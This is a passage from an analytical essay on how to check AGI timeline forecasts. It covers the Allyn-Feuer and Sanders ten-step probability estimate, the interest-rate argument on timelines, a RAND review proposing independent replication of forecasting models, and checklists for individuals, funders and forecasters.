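Only the essay on interest rates was about timing. Ted Sanders, who had entered an essay about timing himself, found this disappointing.

The foundation gave another $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for its 2022 tournament, which the foundation considered the best recent challenge to its own views. The superforecasters in the tournament were less worried about AI than the experts, but they also underestimated AI progress by more than the experts did, which has since weakened the challenge somewhat.

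Neither funder reported changing its views much. In the comments on Open Philanthropy's forum post, Jason Schukraft wrote that the winning entries had not collectively moved the judges' views "a ton". He added that the judges had been looking for challenges, so the winners were naturally more sceptical of AI risk than the judges were. Readers asked for the judges' new probabilities, but the announcement had not included any. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether an essay lowered a judge's estimate from, for example, 45% to 30%, or had no effect.

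The results also misled at least one reader, who took the list of winners as a sign that Open Philanthropy now thought AI less urgent. Another worried that people would defer to the winning essays because of who had chosen them, even though the judges said they did not endorse every argument. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had written a rebuttal of the interest-rate essay, but it had not occurred to him to enter it. A funder that wants to know whether a criticism is sound should therefore invite replies to it.

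### Multiplying the probabilities of ten steps

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) listed ten things that all had to happen for AGI to do most human work by 2043. They estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened, then multiplied the ten probabilities.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers find the necessary algorithms | 60% |
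| AI can learn faster than people do | 40% |
| It costs less than $25 an hour to match a person's work | 16% |
| Companies mass-produce cheap, capable robots | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows enough | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't prevent it | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay, for example by advising caution | 90% |
| No war prevents it | 70% |
| No pandemic prevents it | 90% |
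| No severe depression prevents it | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

Small differences in the estimates change the product a lot. Ten steps at 60% each give 0.6%, ten at 80% give 11%, and ten at 85% give 20%, which was Beckstead's figure. Hardly anyone can tell an 80% chance from an 85% chance on questions like these, but that difference nearly doubles the result. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders themselves warn that multiplying ten probabilities almost always gives a low number.

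The calculation is correct only if each probability takes the earlier successes into account:

P(all) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given 1) × P(step 3, given 1 and 2) × …

Suppose AGI requires ten steps and is equally likely to be easy or hard. Each step has a 95% chance of success if AGI is easy and a 25% chance if it is hard. Considered alone, each step has a 60% chance, and multiplying the ten chances together gives 0.6%. But each success is evidence that AGI is easy, so the second step has an 80% chance once the first has succeeded, and the third has a 90% chance once both have. The correct probability that all ten succeed is 30%, about fifty times higher.

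Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew about this mistake and believed they had avoided it. They assumed that in a world on course for AGI, companies would build chip factories and power plants much faster, but governments would also be more likely to regulate AI and rival countries more likely to start a war. Taking earlier steps into account can therefore lower the result as well as raise it.

Their list shows which estimates matter most. Making any one step certain would raise the overall probability to at most 2.5%, and making the three least likely steps certain would raise it to 14%. Someone who puts the probability at 20% therefore has to disagree with several of their estimates, or think that one underlying cause affects many of the steps.

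A check could start with the 16% for cost, which rests partly on an estimate that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, at least 100,000 times the 10¹⁵ in the middle of Carlsmith's range. A reader could also check whether the 46% for production fully allows for its link to the cost step. Both steps are easier if AGI needs little computing power, and AGI that passed the cost step would probably need less than forecast.

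They also interpreted the question strictly, requiring people to be using AGI at scale by 2043, whereas Open Philanthropy asked when someone would *develop* it. Removing the steps for robots and mass production raises their estimate to 1.4%. Their essay is a good argument that AI is unlikely to take over nearly all work by 2043 unless many things go well together. It is much less informative about when an expensive system might first match people at intellectual work, which they agreed could happen sooner.

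### What interest rates say about timelines

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *AGI and the EMH*, used evidence that doesn't come from AI forecasters at all. If people expect to be much richer in the future, an extra dollar then is worth less to them than a dollar now. They want to spend more today, and will lend only at a high interest rate. People who expect AI to kill everyone also have little reason to save. Either expectation should raise real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation. In a simple textbook model,

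real interest rate = impatience + yearly risk of extinction + γ × expected growth.

γ measures how quickly extra spending loses its value as people get richer. With impatience at 1%, no risk of extinction, growth of 2% and γ equal to 1, the rate is 3%. If everyone were sure the economy would grow by 30% a year, the rate would be 31%.

Long-term real interest rates, over 30 to 50 years, were low when Chow and colleagues wrote, so they concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that period or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) developed the argument into an academic paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*.

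Interest rates are less informative if investors are merely unsure. Suppose they give a probability p that, within 30 years, AI will either kill everyone or make them so rich that a dollar repaid then is worth almost nothing to them. They would pay only 1 − p times the normal price for a bond that repays in 30 years. This raises its yearly yield by

−ln(1 − p) / 30.

A 20% probability of transformative AI within 30 years adds about 0.7 percentage points to interest rates, a 50% probability adds 2.3 and a 90% probability adds 7.7. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors were not close to certain of it, but poor evidence about whether they gave it a 20% chance or none, because ordinary economic news can easily move rates by 0.7 points.

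The main objection is that few investors had thought about transformative AI. Critics in the comments on the contest results pointed out that investors rarely mentioned explosive growth. If investors had not considered transformative AI, their prices are not evidence about it. Sanders replied that people with a lot of money at stake have a strong incentive to be right, so their view is some evidence, though markets had recently mispriced chip companies such as Nvidia. His argument is weaker for a 30-year bond, because a trader who is right about AI may have to wait many years for other investors to agree.

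Expecting AI might also lead people to save more, for example because they hope to live longer or to own a share of the AI economy. More saving would normally lower interest rates. But in a model from *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025), people compete for wealth because it will determine how much AI labour they control, and this competition raises interest rates well before the AI arrives. The model answers the objection for this motive but not for others, such as saving for a longer life. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) adds the objection that economic growth can take different forms. If AI mainly brought new goods that nobody can buy today, people might want to save for them.

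Real rates have risen since the essay appeared. The yield on 30-year inflation-protected US government bonds rose from roughly 1.5% at the beginning of 2023 to roughly 2.5% during 2025. If AI were the only cause and investors' probability had started at zero, the formula above would imply that it rose to about 26%. But government borrowing and heavy spending on data centres can also raise rates, even if nobody expects explosive growth. The rise is too small, and has too many possible causes, to support any particular timeline.

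Sanders had made a similar argument about AI companies. He calculated that a 10% chance of capturing a tenth of the value from doubling the world economy for ten years would be worth about $10 trillion. In 2023, companies were investing far too little to suggest that they believed they had such a chance. Sarma and colleagues report that the largest technology companies now invest more than $300 billion a year in AI infrastructure. Anyone who came to expect late AGI because of Sanders's argument should have moved at least part of the way back toward their earlier forecast.

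### RAND's proposals for regular review

Prizes produce a burst of criticism that doesn't last. In a 2026 review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues propose permanent arrangements for checking AGI forecasts. They found that small teams had built the most influential models and that nobody had systematically replicated Cotra's model or Davidson's extension of it. Volunteers such as titotal and John Crox have checked parts of various models, but each chose what to examine and when to stop.

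Sarma and colleagues want outside teams to rebuild the leading models, vary their inputs and create scenarios in which the models' predictions fail. Other teams would build competing models with different structures. A team that had rebuilt the *AI 2027* model might have found its bug before the scenario became famous.

They also recommend a shared table of the assumptions in each model. Such a table would have put the two estimates of the brain's computing power side by side, so readers could see why one method gave a much lower probability than the other. The table would be more useful if it also recorded corrections. For example, Sarma and colleagues repeat Armstrong and Sotala's finding that expert predictions were indistinguishable from other people's, although Grace had shown ten years earlier that the finding came from a misread column.

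Their third proposal is that forecasting institutions should be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. They give examples of problems with the tests that many forecasts depend on. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced a new model's results. Meta tuned a version of its Llama 4 model for conversation and entered it in a public chatbot ranking, but released a different version.

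The review was less independent than this principle suggests, because GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 drafted most of the text. The review is partly about when the companies that make these models, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, will succeed. Sarma and colleagues found and corrected invented citations, outdated facts and overstated claims in the drafts, and they saw no sign of bias in a particular direction. Language models can also repeat a famous result because it appears often in their training data, and miss an obscure correction. That could explain the error about Armstrong and Sotala, though people make the same mistake.

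Sarma and colleagues also want decision-makers to set explicit triggers for reassessing their plans, such as AI completing software projects that last several weeks or automating more than half of AI research. Later they warn against treating such indicators as "trip wires", because AI has already passed many remarkable thresholds without much change in policy. The warning is compatible with setting triggers if a trigger only requires people to reassess their plans. But then somebody has to be responsible for doing so by a certain date, or decision-makers will probably ignore the next threshold too. The second trigger is also hard for outsiders to observe, since only AI companies have most of the relevant data, and they can count automated research in whichever way suits them.

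The most practical proposal may be regular forecasting tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away. Sarma and colleagues cite an experiment by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt between 2021 and 2023, in which forecasters predicted scores on AI tests. Machine-learning researchers made better-calibrated forecasts in the second year, but superforecasters continued to underestimate progress. Two years are too few to show that the researchers learned from feedback. A longer series of tournaments could show that, but it still wouldn't show who is right about AGI.

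### Whether the methods agree independently

Sarma and colleagues rate six signals by how consistent and independent they are.

| Signal | Rating | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in computing power | High | More computing power may not be enough |
| Investment in AI | High | Investors can be irrational |
| AGI forecasts moving earlier | High | Definitions differ and participants may be biased |
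| Models improving predictably as they grow | Medium | The pattern may end |
| Specific AGI dates | Low | Forecasters have no record on AGI |
| Forecasts of economic effects | Low | Nobody knows how fast AI will spread |

The rating for investment is hard to reconcile with the discussion that accompanies it. According to that discussion, the companies investing the most also make some of the boldest forecasts, so the investments and forecasts reinforce each other instead of providing independent confirmation. Companies may also invest mainly because they fear falling behind a competitor. The spending is real and makes more computing power available, but it should probably not get a high rating for independence as evidence of when AGI will arrive.

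The third rating depends on surveys, forecasting platforms and models based on computing power all moving towards earlier dates. Sarma and colleagues call these methods independent, although they also warn about shared networks and incentives. They cite Grace's survey, Metaculus and Todd's review as evidence of the movement, but Todd's review covers the other two. They also mention an "independent European policy assessment" that reached similar dates, but this is the review by Negele and colleagues, which examined the same kind of evidence and which RAND also published.

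ChatGPT and its successors probably influenced all three methods. Survey respondents used them, Metaculus users read about them, and modellers revised their estimates of spending and algorithms after companies trained these systems. Their development is a good reason to expect AGI sooner, but only one reason. If the errors of the three methods have a correlation of 0.6, for example, they are equivalent to about 1.4 independent methods. Sarma and colleagues are right that forecasts have moved earlier, but a reader who has already taken recent AI progress into account should not move her own date again for each method that responded to it.

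A better test would be to consider what each method could have shown if AGI were far away. Survey estimates could have stayed at 2060 despite ChatGPT, so the fact that they moved is some evidence that AGI is not far away. Interest rates would be a useful addition because bond traders have little contact with AI forecasters, although the traders may also have given AI little thought.

### Three objections to investing in review

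If AGI is very close, a new institution may not be ready in time. Sarma and colleagues admit that under the shortest timelines most of their proposals will not matter. They still recommend them because building something unnecessary would be a much smaller mistake than neglecting something important. On Ord's estimate, an institution that took five years to become useful would still have about a four in five chance of being in time. It is also circular to reject a check on a forecast because there would be no time for one if the forecast were right. But the risk of being too late is a good reason to start with quick checks. titotal's critique came out about two months after the model, far sooner than anyone could have set up and staffed a new institute.

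Another objection is that AGI may not be a single threshold, because AI abilities are uneven. Sarma and colleagues reply that AGI is still coherent if it means matching experts at *every* task. But they concede that a system that exceeds people in 80% of fields might be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what the other 20% requires.

Their review mentions a proposed AGI score based on ten areas of human cognition, on which GPT-4 gets 27% and GPT-5 gets 57%. A straight line through these scores, plotted by release date, reaches 100% in early 2029, but the average doesn't show how long the last part would take. If the ten areas count equally, a system with no long-term memory could score 90%. A reviewer who only checked the calculations behind the 2029 date would miss this problem. Reviews should therefore examine the choice of target first, and tracking each area separately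 would be more informative than tracking the average.

Forecasts can also change what they predict. Gordon Moore's 1965 observation about the number of components on a chip became a target for the industry, and he later called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". A forecast of early AGI may attract money and talent that make AGI arrive sooner, or lead governments to slow it down.

Suppose AGI would arrive in 20 years if nobody published a forecast, and a prominent forecaster says 10. If her forecast speeds up development by 3 years, AGI arrives after 17 years, so she is wrong by 7 years instead of 10 and gets too much credit. If her forecast instead leads governments to delay AGI by 3 years, it arrives after 23 years and she gets too much blame. Her reasons for saying 10 are the same in both cases. Track records are therefore less reliable for influential forecasters, which makes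 it more important to examine the basis of their forecasts. Forecasters can reduce the problem by giving separate dates for different policies, as Sarma and colleagues suggest when they ask how timelines would change under different investment or diplomatic choices.

### What a check requires from different people

An individual with ten hours can't rebuild a model or verify its data, but she can find out whether she should rely on it:

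1. One hour: she compares her options under an early and a late date. If she would choose the same one, she can stop.
2. Two hours: she reads the original forecast and writes down its definition, its conditions and its probabilities for the years that matter to her.
3. Two hours: she reads the best published criticism of it and the forecaster's reply, and notes what the forecaster concedes.
4. Three hours: she changes the most important inputs one at a time. If the forecast has no model she can use, she looks for the assumption that the argument could least do without and considers how the date would change without it.
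5. Two hours: she finds a forecast that uses a different method, decides on the probabilities she will use, and records whose work they depend on.

A funder can pay for the work that takes longer. It should begin with the forecast that most affects its own grants, and hire people with no stake in the result to replicate it. An open essay contest may turn up ideas the funder has not considered, but entrants have to guess which ones would matter. If a funder holds a contest, it should state in advance which changes in probability would alter its spending, as Beckstead did. It should also record each judge's probabilities before and after the contest, publish both, and set aside money for replies to the winning entries. A funder could pay a small team for several months of replication with $225,000, and it would have a result even if the team found no serious error.

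The funder also has to disclose its ties to the people it pays. When Open Philanthropy awarded a $75,000 prize to the Forecasting Research Institute, it disclosed that it had not funded the tournament but had recommended $6.3 million in grants for the institute's later research. Readers could then decide how much weight to give the prize.

A forecaster who publishes a number can save everyone else much of this effort by publishing the following with it:

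- the probability for each year, the exact event and any conditions
- the data and code, with a clear distinction between measurements and guesses
- how far the date moves when each main input changes
- which other forecasts influenced the number, and what it would have been without them
- several predictions for the next 6 to 24 months, with a statement of how each result would change the forecast
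- a dated list of revisions that separates corrected mistakes from new evidence

Most of this takes little extra time for a forecaster who has already built a model. A forecaster without a model can still provide the first, fourth and fifth items, and should say plainly that the number is a personal judgement. Offering a reward for errors is cheap, but it works only if the forecaster has published enough for others to find errors.
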